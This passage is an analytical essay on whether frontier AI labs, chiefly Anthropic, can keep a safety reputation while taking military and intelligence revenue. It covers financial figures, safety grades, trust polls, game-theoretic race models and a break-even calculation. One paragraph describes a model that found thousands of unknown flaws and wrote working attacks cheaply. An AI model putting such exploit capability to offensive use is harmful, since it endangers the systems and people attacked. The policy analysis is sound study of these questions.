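# Can an AI lab's reputation for safety survive the dual-use revenue it needs to stay at the frontier?

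## Frontier labs, dual-use money and what a safety reputation is

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the usual examples, and Meta, xAI and several Chinese firms compete close behind. Some of the people who run these companies think powerful AI could be catastrophic but build it anyway. They reason that someone will build it, and that careful people will have more influence over how it turns out if they are at the front. Staying there takes a great deal of money and the goodwill of governments, and some of both comes from armies, intelligence agencies and other buyers who may use a model to do harm. A lab that takes the money may lose the trust of people who believed in its caution, and that trust was much of the case for having the lab at the front.

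### What the frontier costs and who pays

Most of the cost is computing power, which the industry calls compute. A lab needs huge numbers of specialised chips to train a model, and then more to run it for customers. Rivals release a better model within months, so the lab keeps spending between models.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its accounts in autumn 2026 ahead of a planned share listing. Its revenue for July to September 2026 was $16,956 million, about twelve times the $1,382 million of a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). It still made an operating loss of $567 million, which it attributed mainly to $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice and $2.0 billion of charges for a donation-matching scheme. Its future purchase commitments and leases came to about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it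 for compute and infrastructure. About $70 billion of that falls due within twelve months (ABC News, 2026, *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*), while four quarters at the third-quarter rate would bring in just under $68 billion. Anthropic therefore has to keep growing or keep raising money to meet these commitments and pay salaries.

OpenAI has made similar bets. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in November 2025 that the company had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years and expected annualised revenue to pass $20 billion by year-end. Google DeepMind is in an easier position because it belongs to Alphabet and can draw on profits from search and advertising.

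The money comes from customers, investors, cloud companies and governments. Customers are the largest source of income. At the end of September 2026, Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers who had each brought in at least $100,000 over the past year, including about 250 who had each brought in more than $10 million. Investors supply the capital. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counts $141 billion raised and $131 billion still on hand, which matters for any claim that the company needs a particular contract to survive. Cloud companies are both suppliers and shareholders. Google owns part of Anthropic, and Anthropic has committed about $121.3 billion to Google's cloud. Governments also buy licences and services, though their power to permit or forbid a lab's activities may matter more to the lab than their payments.

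Competition keeps frontier labs under pressure. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts and contractual discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the company expects to lose to its rivals unless its models come to do much of the work of building their successors. If that is right, a lab must keep advancing to hold its place at the frontier.

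### Dual-use revenue by degrees

Dual-use revenue is income from a technology with both civilian and military or otherwise harmful uses, when the buyer or the use is, or may be, on the harmful side. These contracts differ in how directly the technology contributes to harm. A defence ministry may buy the same writing and spreadsheet assistant as an insurance company, and the assistant then plays no part in using weapons. An intelligence agency that uses a model to translate and summarise intercepted messages is nearer to harm, because an officer may act on the summary against a particular person. In cyber operations, the model's output can itself be a weapon, such as code that breaks into a network. In target selection, the model ranks people or buildings for attack. The most direct use is a model that steers a weapon or decides when to fire it.

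The uses along this scale differ mainly in how many human decisions come between the model's output and the injury. The boundaries are soft, since a summary written for an analyst can be used to compile a target list the next day, and the supplier may never learn of it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recounts that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded he did not know how the US military had used Claude in connection with a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children.

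Judging a sale requires knowing the buyer, the safeguards and the usage restrictions (contract or policy terms that forbid certain uses), as well as the model. In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which its announcement describes as the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is on general sale, while organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. The capabilities of an earlier Mythos help explain the split. It found thousands of unknown flaws across nearly every major operating system and browser and wrote working attacks on them, in some runs for less than $50. A bank's security team would use a list of such flaws to repair its systems, but an intelligence service could use the same list to break into someone else's.

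### Who holds a safety reputation

A safety reputation is the belief that a developer will give up something of value to avoid harm. Any company can promise caution, so observers learn little from the promise until keeping it means losing a sale, missing a release date or alienating an ally in government. Five audiences hold this belief separately, and each can give or withhold something different.

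Researchers who can train frontier models are scarce and can choose their employer, so a lab they regard as careful may hire people whom a richer rival cannot. Resignations, open letters and accepted job offers are evidence of whether researchers regard a lab this way.

Renewals and market share measure how much business customers give a lab. User surveys are a poor measure of trust, because people can be satisfied with a tool without having any view on whether its maker would give up money for safety. YouGov (2026) found that 33.7% of recent US users of generative AI like or prefer using ChatGPT most, against 18.2% for Google's Gemini. Claude came first for satisfaction in TechRadar's *Claude wins out in major user satisfaction survey, beating Gemini and ChatGPT*, with a net score of 56.2 to Gemini's 46.5.

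Governments give labs access to contracts, classified networks and, lately, the market itself. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 within days of its release. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request. Congress may go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes one bill that would require approval before any advanced model is released. Officials may value a lab's caution when they are worried about a dangerous model but resent it when it constrains their own plans, which is roughly what happened when Anthropic refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

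A careful lab with a small share of the market can still matter if its rivals copy its practices, and the test is whether they adopt similar policies. Labs can also copy each other's weaker practices. The Future of Life Institute describes Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as all having once banned military applications and then gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026.

The public gives political support through opinion, votes and donations. Leading the Future, a campaign fund opposed to AI regulation, started with more than $100 million, some of it from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. According to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), the fund reported no new donations for the third quarter of 2026, while funds that favour safety rules had become a major force.

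A lab's reputation is separate from its conduct, which is what it builds, sells, tests, refuses and discloses. A lab can change its conduct under a classified contract without outsiders knowing. Its reputation can also suffer when a scandal at a competitor turns people against the whole industry, even if the lab itself has done nothing to cause it.

### Ratings of conduct

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the best-known comparison of labs' safety practices. For the July 2026 edition, it collected public documents and company questionnaires up to June 3 and sorted them under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on the American school scale, where an A is worth 4.0, and the Institute averaged their grades. Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66), ahead of OpenAI (C, 2.28), Google DeepMind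 (C, 2.01) and Meta (D+, 1.32). The Chinese firms Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. On existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of very advanced systems, no company averaged above a D+.

The grades are useful for comparing labs, with some reservations. Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai returned the questionnaire, and they hold the top five places. One indicator gives credit for answering, though careful firms may also be more willing to answer. Another gives credit for endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the Institute organised. A firm that discloses a lot will tend to score better than an equally careful firm that discloses little.

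Military work also counts for little in the total, so a lab could move much further into dual-use work and keep its rank. The Institute first included an indicator for military work in this edition, as one of nine under "current harms". Reviewers criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", but the company still received a B- in that domain, the highest grade there.

Testing the models themselves avoids some of the dependence on paperwork. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports on a December 2026 effort that found large differences in how leading models behave as autonomous agents. The worst results were among open models, whose weights anyone can download. These tests assess only the model's behavior, though, and a lab can still supply a well-behaved model to a customer who uses it to select targets.

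### Polls on trust

The most detailed figures on public trust in named companies come from the polling firm Morning Consult. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) gives results for March and April 2026 from continuous surveys of US adults, with 700 to 5,000 respondents a month for each brand. Respondents say whether they trust the brand "to do the right thing", and can answer "don't know / no opinion". The table shows these results alongside the safety grades. Net trust is the share who trust a brand minus the share who distrust it.

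| Company (brand in the poll) | Safety grade, Future of Life Institute | Trust, Laughlin | Distrust | No opinion | Change in net trust, year to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 17% | 9% | 73% | +1.4 points |
| OpenAI | C | 32% | 23% | 44% | −2.2 points |
| Google (Gemini) | C | 38% | 15% | 47% | +6 points |
| Meta (Meta AI) | D+ | 38% | 30% | 32% | −5 points |

Public trust and expert safety grades do not move together. Gemini gained six points of net trust in a year, while Google DeepMind's safety grade was C in both December 2025 and July 2026. As many Americans trust Meta's AI as trust Google's, but twice as many distrust Meta's. Most people have no opinion about the company that experts rate highest.

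That last fact explains much of the disagreement between polls. Anthropic ranked 15th and OpenAI 68th in a reputation survey of the hundred most visible US companies that Axios (2026) published in May. The Harris Poll (2026), which ran it, surveyed 18,523 Americans between February 13 and March 3, but each company's score rests on about 325 people who said they were familiar with that company. Anthropic's high rank therefore reflects a good opinion among people who already know it. *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?* (Alvarez, Clark and Halsey, 2026) asked 2,187 registered voters in March which companies they had heard of, and 74% selected OpenAI and 47% Anthropic.

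An August poll by CNBC and Generation Lab suggests the opposite. More than three in four Americans aged 18 to 34 said they did not trust Amodei to act responsibly with AI, and roughly 70% said the same of Altman, according to The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026). TechSpot adds that at least 65% distrusted each of the nine executives listed, and that the most trusted, Microsoft's Satya Nadella, was trusted by 35%. Those two figures add up to 100%, so respondents apparently could not answer "don't know". Many could not place the man they were asked about, so they may well have been judging the industry instead.

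The AI industry is unpopular. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) reports that 23% of those polled in contested congressional districts in July viewed AI companies favourably and 65% unfavourably. In a February Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop AI responsibly, according to The Next Web (2026). In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five surveys of attitudes to AI and found that wording shifts the numbers a good deal, but negative views outnumber positive ones in all five.

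Of these questions, the closest to measuring a safety reputation comes from a Morning Consult survey of 1,048 adults on May 6, in which 13% agreed that US AI companies are sincerely interested in limiting the harm their products can do. Most labs therefore have little safety reputation to lose with the general public. Whatever reputation they have is probably concentrated among staff, business customers and officials, whom no pollster regularly surveys about it.

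### Mission drift and five questions

Mission drift is a lasting shift in an organisation's conduct away from its stated purpose, usually towards whoever pays for it. Official purposes are often too broad to measure drift against. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Its directors could defend nearly any contract under those words. Drift is easier to detect against a narrower promise, such as a published ban on military use that a company later deletes. A series of changes is suspicious if they all favour the same paying customer and nobody reverses them. A single exception is not yet drift, and neither is a change of mind that costs the organisation money.

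Five questions keep money, conduct and reputation apart in any particular case:

1. How large was the money, in itself and as a share of what the organisation lived on?
2. Was it needed? An organisation may say it could not have kept its position otherwise, and its other income and its reserves are the check on that.
3. What limits did the organisation set on the work, and could it see whether the customer kept to them?
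4. What happened to its conduct afterwards, measured against what it had promised before the money came?
5. What happened to its reputation with each audience: staff, customers, governments, rivals and the public?

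## The argument for taking the work, premise by premise

Labs that sell to armies and intelligence agencies rarely set out their reasons as a single argument. Their executives give parts of it in essays and interviews, and sympathetic outsiders fill in the rest. Put together, it has six premises:

1. Labs at the frontier have influence over safety that others lack.
2. Staying there requires money or political permission that only dual-use work brings.
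3. If a careful lab declines the work, a less careful one takes its place.
4. The careful lab can enforce limits on the work.
5. Its aims survive the dependence.
6. The audiences whose trust gives it influence go on trusting it.

The conclusion is that a careful lab reduces risk more by taking the work than by refusing it.

The argument needs all six premises, so modest doubts about each add up. If the premises were independent and each had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all six were true would be about 53%. But they are connected, and a reason to accept one is sometimes a reason to doubt another.

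### Premise 1: influence at the frontier

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives mainly research reasons for staying at the frontier. The company believed that the most serious problems might appear only in systems near human ability, so researchers without such systems could not study them. Some safety methods also work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers against written principles. Anthropic expected that if large models turned out to be very dangerous, only people working with them could produce convincing evidence of it.

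On this view, buying access is not enough for a researcher, because a paying customer can send a model questions and read the answers but cannot examine its internal computations or experiment freely with its training. *The Checklist*, a plan for AI safety by an Anthropic researcher, likewise treats access to frontier technology as a condition for much of the company's safety work.

A leading lab may also influence its rivals. Fortune (2025) describes Amodei's hope for a "race to the top", in which companies compete to build safer systems. Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy on managing catastrophic risks, partly so that others would follow. Legislators may listen to a leading lab too. Amodei recalls in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that Anthropic helped pass laws in California, New York and Illinois that require developers to disclose their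 safety procedures.

But a lab gains this influence by building the technology it considers dangerous. Anthropic acknowledged this in 2023, when it called the risk of speeding up dangerous technology a difficult trade-off. It had trained the first Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research before putting it on sale. Critics think the later releases far outweigh the benefit of that delay, because every strong model pushes rivals to release their own. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race leaves less time and money for work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend) and encourages secrecy.

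A lab that takes the lead may make the labs behind it less careful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development in a game against an opponent. Those who had fallen behind chose the unsafe option more often, and players also responded to their opponent's last move. They were not running companies, so we can't infer from the experiment how strong the effect would be among labs. If the pattern carries over, a careful lab that takes the lead gains influence but also makes the labs it has passed less careful.

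Anthropic answered that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers working with systems far behind the frontier. This argument is persuasive for research that needs the largest models but weaker for other research, since outsiders can do a good deal of interpretability work (the study of a model's internal computations) on smaller open models.

### Premise 2: money and permission

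A lab can need billions of dollars for chips without needing that money to come from a defence ministry. By autumn 2026, Anthropic's revenue and reserves were so large that a military contract would have had to bring in billions a year to determine whether the company stayed at the frontier. A smaller contract might make that difference for a poorer lab.

Political permission is the stronger half of the premise. Officials may be less willing to let a lab release a model if it has refused to help the military. But the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 even though the company had supplied the military with Claude. By then, Anthropic had fallen out with the Pentagon over its limits on Claude's use. Officials' goodwill seems to last only while the lab keeps agreeing to their requests, so renewing it may require another concession each time.

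Amodei's case for defence work does not depend on Anthropic needing the money. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he says that democracies should use AI to resist autocracies, and that this is why Anthropic supplies American and allied defence and intelligence agencies (quoted in Mowshowitz, *On The Adolescence of Technology*). His later essay compares a country without powerful AI, facing one that has it, to a medieval army facing Marines from the Second World War. If he is right, the work is good in itself and needs no other justification.

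*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* disputes that Chinese repression justifies an American arms programme. Amodei concedes that the Chinese people would be the most likely victims of their government's AI, and a government's treatment of its own citizens does not show that it threatens other countries. Amodei would reply that capability is enough to worry about, because a state with a long lead could dominate the others whatever it now intends. That reply supports having some defence against such a state, but a general argument about China cannot settle whether a particular contract contributes to that defence.

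Other critics accept that the frontier is expensive but draw the opposite conclusion, that only profit-maximisers can stay there. Investors and cloud companies put up enormous sums and can choose which labs to back. A lab that might withhold a finished product for altruistic reasons is a bad investment, so it gets less compute and falls behind. This can happen without anyone at the surviving labs becoming cynical, because the backers are choosing among companies, not changing people's motives. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, Microsoft, the company's main backer, offered jobs to him and his staff, and he was back in charge within days.

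Defenders answer that investors will tolerate caution if customers pay for it, and that founders and trustees can keep enough control to resist the remaining pressure. The selection theory can be tested, because it predicts that no lab will give up something large for safety and then remain at the frontier. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms in 2026 is the closest thing to a counterexample.

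### Premise 3: someone else will do it

Replaceability is the claim that refusing a job changes little because someone else will do it. In his January essay, Amodei applied this claim to AI development as a whole. He wrote that if one company did not build powerful AI, others would do so nearly as fast, and that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would continue.

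The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the reasoning its best-known form in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), in order to attack it. In his example, George has a new doctorate in chemistry, poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague can get him a post in a laboratory that does research on chemical and biological weapons. George says he opposes such weapons. The colleague replies that the research will go on without him, and that the post would otherwise go to another young chemist who has no scruples and would push the work harder. If only outcomes count, George should accept, because his family will be better off and the weapons will arrive later.

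Williams did not dispute the calculation, but objected that it makes George responsible for what the other chemist would do in the same way as for what he does himself. In Williams's view, a person loses his integrity if he must drop his deepest commitments whenever somebody else's plans mean that doing so would produce the best outcome.

A lab's researchers have integrity in this sense and may resign over it. The company itself does not, but the argument still applies to its reputation for safety. A lab that accepts every job a worse rival would otherwise take never gives anything up, so outsiders cannot tell it from a lab that does not care about safety.

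Jonathan Glover, another British philosopher, considered when the excuse works, judging by consequences, in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975). In his best-known example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred villagers are each eating a bowl of a hundred beans. Each bandit takes one villager's bowl. The next week, each bandit instead takes a single bean from every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry, but no bandit has made a difference that any of them could notice. Glover concluded that a share in a harm counts even when it is too small to perceive. By the same reasoning, a lab that speeds up a race by a few weeks cannot excuse itself by saying that a few weeks don't matter. Glover also insisted on counting side effects, since one person's decision to refuse or accept can encourage others to do the same.

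George's colleague takes it as given that someone else will do the work if George declines, but real suppliers have to estimate how likely that is. Suppose, for illustration, that a piece of work does 10 units of harm if a careful supplier does it, 12 if a careless one does, and none if nobody does. If the careful supplier declines, there is less harm on average whenever the chance of a careless replacement is below 10/12, or about 83%. The closer the two suppliers are in the harm they would do, the more certain replacement has to be before it can justify taking the work.

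When many firms can do a job equally well, at the same price and straight away, one that refuses will almost certainly be replaced. A hundred companies can supply a defence ministry with office laptops, so a refusal by one of them only changes which company gets the order. The argument that someone else will do the work fails when there are few capable suppliers, when the second choice is worse, or when the buyer must go without for months while switching suppliers. It also fails when a public refusal changes what other suppliers, their staff or legislators are prepared to do.

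Frontier AI falls between these cases. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reports 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work) in 37 countries in 2020, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. But only a handful of companies can train a model near the frontier, and fewer have one installed on a classified network. A refusal therefore delays the work by perhaps months, not years. In 2026 rivals accepted terms that Anthropic had refused.

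Labs also cause some of the replaceability themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that when one side races, the other becomes more likely to race too. The haste a lab points to in its rivals may therefore be a reaction to its own.

### A race that each lab joins for good reasons

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level, which represents its talent, money and other resources, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works without disaster. A team that skips every precaution gets its highest possible score, but if it wins, disaster is certain.

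A team gets 1 for winning safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity", which measures how much it minds losing. At an enmity of 0, the team is as happy for a rival to win safely as to win itself, and at 1 it minds a rival's safe win as much as a disaster.

When the teams know one another's capability, they reach an equilibrium in which no team can do better by changing its choice alone. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 0.5 and the leader is ahead by 0.2. If the leader chose full safety, the runner-up could win by setting its own safety just under 0.8. Its expected payoff would then be almost 0.8, compared with 0.5 if the leader won safely. The leader therefore has to cut safety to 0.4, where the runner-up gains nothing by overtaking. The runner-up would need safety below 0.2 to win, so its expected payoff from winning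 would be less than the 0.2 it can expect from losing. With the leader's safety at 0.4, the chance of disaster is 60%.

The winner's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2, raising the enmity from 0.5 to 1 reduces safety from 0.4 to 0.2 and increases the chance of disaster from 60% to 80%. If the enmity stays at 0.5, increasing the lead to 0.4 reduces the chance of disaster to 20%.

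*Racing to the precipice*, by Armstrong and his co-authors, found that more teams and more enmity between them can both increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, it also found that the danger grows as the teams learn more about one another. In a later model, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the effect depends on what the teams learn. Teams that find they are far apart may compete less hard, while teams that find they are close may cut more corners.

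Each team in the model rationally picks the safety level that is best for it given what the others do, and all of them end up worse off. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) shows this with a formula for a firm's average payoff before anyone knows who is ahead. The formula multiplies the expected level of safety by the value of winning or losing, weighted by the chance of each. With three firms and an enmity of 0.5, each would average 0.67 under a rule that forced full safety on everyone, and 0.27 if competition lowered expected safety to 0.4. Every firm would prefer the rule, but without it, a firm would lose out by choosing full safety alone. Anthropic gave a similar reason in 2026 when it weakened its pledge to pause.

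*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives illustrative numbers for the gap between what labs do when they compete and what would benefit them jointly. Three labs divide their compute between customers, safety work and research on stronger models. A catastrophe at any of them ruins all three, and the first to arrive is more likely to win a commercial prize. When they race, the period in which AI takes over AI research lasts 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. A common rule chosen for their joint benefit would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance to 4.1%.

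Competition for the prize is the main reason labs don't slow down. At the racing pace, one more month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard by 0.083. Impatience and each lab's disregard for the danger to others explain only why a lab would turn down a month that saved less than 0.0075, so the competition has to account for the rest of the gap.

These figures describe a scenario. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the pull of the prize so that racing labs would put half their compute into research. The model therefore assumes that labs race that fast and works out what their incentives must be like if they do.

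Gan finds that when one lab slows to the coordinated pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the safety that a common rule would bring. Labs are therefore right that stopping alone achieves much less. But the same finding gives them a strong reason to want a rule that binds everyone, so the argument for taking the work is much less convincing when it comes from a lab that resists such a rule.

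It is also unclear whether racing is the best move regardless of what competitors do. Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here for himself, imagines two countries that could race to superintelligence. One of them estimates a 50% chance of extinction if it rushes and gets there first, 60% if its competitor does, and 10% if neither rushes. If it expects its competitor to rush, it has good reason to rush too. If it expects restraint, rushing would raise the risk of extinction by 40 percentage points, and winning may not be worth that.

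Carlsmith's example is closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, each hunter wants to cooperate if the other does, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by defecting even when the other cooperates. In Carlsmith's example, everyone racing and everyone waiting are both stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on what each side expects the other to do.

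Conditional commitments are useful in such a game. A lab can promise to slow down if named rivals do the same and let outsiders check. If they refuse, it has not fallen behind, and if they accept, all of them reach an outcome they prefer. Carlsmith acknowledges that the promise needs reliable verification and does not work on a rival who thinks the danger is imaginary. He is more hopeful about regulation within one country, where a government can impose the same terms on every company.

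The United States has not gone that far. On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. The accord has no penalties and does not limit how fast labs develop AI. Gan finds that it would not slow the race, though audits could lower the risk in other ways. In the model, even requiring every lab to devote a quarter of its compute to safety would lower the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 53.6%.

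Amodei wants more than the accord provides. He proposes compulsory tests by qualified outsiders for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could then block a model that failed. This would weaken the excuse that a careless rival will soon release the same thing, at least when that rival is subject to American law.

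### Premise 4: limits on the work

A supplier can put limits in the contract, train the model to refuse certain tasks, and keep the right to cut off service. In his January essay, Amodei called domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda entirely illegitimate. He was less categorical about fully autonomous weapons, which have defensive uses, and asked for great caution and safeguards. Mowshowitz agrees that such lines are hard to draw, but adds that a line works only if the supplier gives something up to hold it.

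To enforce a contract term, a supplier needs to know when the buyer breaches it and have leverage to respond. On a classified network, the supplier usually cannot see a breach. Leverage is the deeper problem, because it comes from being hard to replace. A buyer that dislikes a limit can switch to a more willing rival if there is one. If no rival can do the work, the limit has force, but refusing the contract would also have delayed the work. A lab that says both "they would only go elsewhere" and "they will respect our terms" therefore needs to explain how both can be true.

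Timing is part of the explanation. Moving a classified system to another model may take months, so a lab that will soon be replaceable can still bargain in the meantime. It may also win small limits that the buyer would not switch suppliers to avoid, and these could be worth having. Neither the delay nor these limits would give the lab much power over the uses the buyer wants most.

Unlike a contract, a law applies to every supplier, so an agency couldn't escape it by finding a more obliging lab. Amodei proposes banning fully autonomous weapons in domestic law enforcement and closing the loophole that lets agencies buy Americans' data in bulk from private companies. For autonomous weapons abroad, he wants some form of outside control, perhaps an "off switch" held by judges or a review panel. Until Congress passes such rules, the limits depend on the lab's bargaining power.

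### Premise 5: aims that survive the dependence

Dependence on a customer can change an organisation without anyone deciding to abandon its purpose. Staff get used to the customer, the organisation starts to budget for the income, and managers promote people who are good at keeping the contract. Each new request is only slightly worse than the last one the organisation accepted.

Critics see signs of this in how Anthropic talks about evidence. In 2023 Anthropic described a pessimistic scenario in which nobody can make very advanced AI safe, and said it would "always act under the assumption" that it might be in one unless it had sufficient evidence otherwise. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that much more significant action would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger". The critic Harlan Stewart, in a comparison that Mowshowitz reproduces, accuses the company of reversing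 the burden of proof. He argues that others now need evidence that Anthropic's work is dangerous, when the company once needed evidence that it was safe.

The comparison is suggestive, but the older passage concerns how Anthropic itself should act, while the newer one comes from a discussion of how far governments should go in coercing companies that may not share Anthropic's fears. Amodei's position also hardened within months. In his later essay, he says that the risks are now clearly here and that disclosure rules are no longer enough. A company moving steadily towards the interests of those who pay it would be unlikely to ask for a regulator that could block its products, unless it thought the rules would hurt its rivals more.

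There can also be good reasons to rewrite a promise. Amodei says that a company with a rigid list of safety requirements can put 95% of its compliance effort into things that turn out to matter very little, while the largest risks are missing from the list. That is plausible, but a company that merely found the list inconvenient would say the same. Outsiders can check whether the revisions tighten requirements as well as loosen them, because a company that learns one safeguard is useless should sometimes also learn that another needs to be stricter and more expensive.

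Anthropic has tried to protect its purpose through its corporate structure. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can elect a majority of the board. Critics who think that only profit-maximisers survive doubt that the trustees would resist pressure from investors and compute suppliers, and cite OpenAI's board as the precedent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that AI will soon be too capable to entrust fully to either companies or governments, and that the industry should look for stronger structures than the Trust. Given his view, Anthropic cannot reasonably ask the public to trust, without evidence, that it will keep to its purpose.

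### Premise 6: audiences that go on trusting

Caution has been good for business so far. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's focus on safety has helped it win large companies as customers. Large firms want software that behaves predictably and does not embarrass them, so it makes sense for them to buy from a careful supplier.

However, different audiences may judge military work differently. An official may see it as a sign of reliability, while a researcher who joined to prevent disasters may see it as a betrayal. Corporate customers may not care unless their access is at risk. A lab can therefore keep enough trust to continue selling but lose the trust that attracted unusually good researchers or made its warnings credible.

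A lab can also keep trust that it no longer deserves. Some critics hold that safety staff make a lab look safer than it is. They say that the staff's presence reassures legislators and recruits, that the company can cite their papers, and that much of their work improves the product. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Safety researchers helped develop it, and it made chatbots pleasant enough to sell. In 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control superhuman AI. It dissolved the team the next year.

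Anthropic maintains that work of this kind is real safety research even though it makes money, because later techniques built on it and a useful safety method gives other developers a reason to adopt it. Another argument is that engineers who build stronger models resent a delayed release far more than losing 5% of the compute, so a safety team can get a great deal done without conflict. Critics reply that management tolerates such a team because it never delays anything. The two sides could agree to test this by checking whether safety staff have ever stopped or postponed a product that the company wanted to sell.

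A lab whose aims change will lose influence and do limited further damage if its audiences notice, but if they don't, it will keep its influence and use it badly. Continued trust therefore helps the argument only when it depends on how the lab behaves, so polls and customer lists cannot establish this premise by themselves.

### A break-even example

A simple calculation shows what a lab must do for the argument to hold. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody can measure the real ones. Suppose a careful lab speeds up the race by staying in it, which adds 2 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. Its research, example and advice remove 3 points if it stays true to its aims, but none if it drifts.

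Let *p* be the chance that the lab stays true to its purpose. Staying in rather than dropping out changes the risk by 2 − 3*p* points, which is a reduction only if *p* is greater than two thirds. A lab with a 60% chance of staying true should therefore leave, even though it would probably stay true. In general, *p* has to exceed the risk added divided by the risk removed.

| Assumption | Risk added by staying | Risk removed if true to its aims | Chance of staying true needed |
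|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2 points | 3 points | 67% |
| Smaller speed-up | 1 point | 3 points | 33% |
| Larger speed-up | 3 points | 3 points | 100% |
| More influence | 2 points | 4 points | 50% |
| Less influence | 2 points | 2.5 points | 80% |
| Both twice as large | 4 points | 6 points | 67% |
| A lab that drifts adds another point | 2 points, or 3 after drift | 3 points | 75% |

The overall size of the danger doesn't affect the threshold, because doubling both the speed-up and the influence leaves it unchanged. Two people can agree that AI is extremely dangerous and still disagree about whether a careful lab should exist. The ratio of speed-up to influence matters most, and near the starting case the threshold is somewhat more sensitive to the speed-up. Reducing the speed-up by one point halves the threshold, while increasing the influence by one point lowers it only to 50%.

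Replaceability reduces the speed-up for which the lab is responsible. If rivals would have produced half of it anyway, the lab is responsible for 1 point and the threshold falls to 33%. If they would have produced all of it, the threshold is zero and any chance of doing good justifies staying. This is why proponents stress that others would build the technology nearly as fast, and why evidence that labs spur one another on is so damaging to their case.

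The 3-point benefit also depends on rivals and officials listening to the lab. If they listen to a faithful lab only 80% of the time, the average benefit falls to 2.4 points, and the lab needs an 83% chance of staying faithful to justify taking the work.

The case for staying in the race doesn't by itself justify taking a military contract, because a lab might be able to refuse the contract and stay. Suppose the lab's chance of remaining true to its aims is 90% without the contract and 80% with it. Staying then lowers the risk by 0.7 points without the contract and by 0.4 points with it. If refusing forces the lab out of the race, the lab has no effect on the risk. On these figures, it should refuse if its chance of staying in the race without the money is above 57%.

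## Military money and the first silicon chips, 1958 to 1970

The early chip industry is the best historical evidence that a company may need military money to stay at the frontier. An integrated circuit, or chip, is a complete electronic circuit in one piece of semiconductor, usually silicon. Its inventors were Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments, who demonstrated a working version in the late summer of 1958, and Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor, who applied for a patent in July 1959 on a version that suited mass production. For several years afterwards, nearly all the chips made in the United States went to the government, mostly for missiles and spacecraft.

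### Why the armed forces wanted chips

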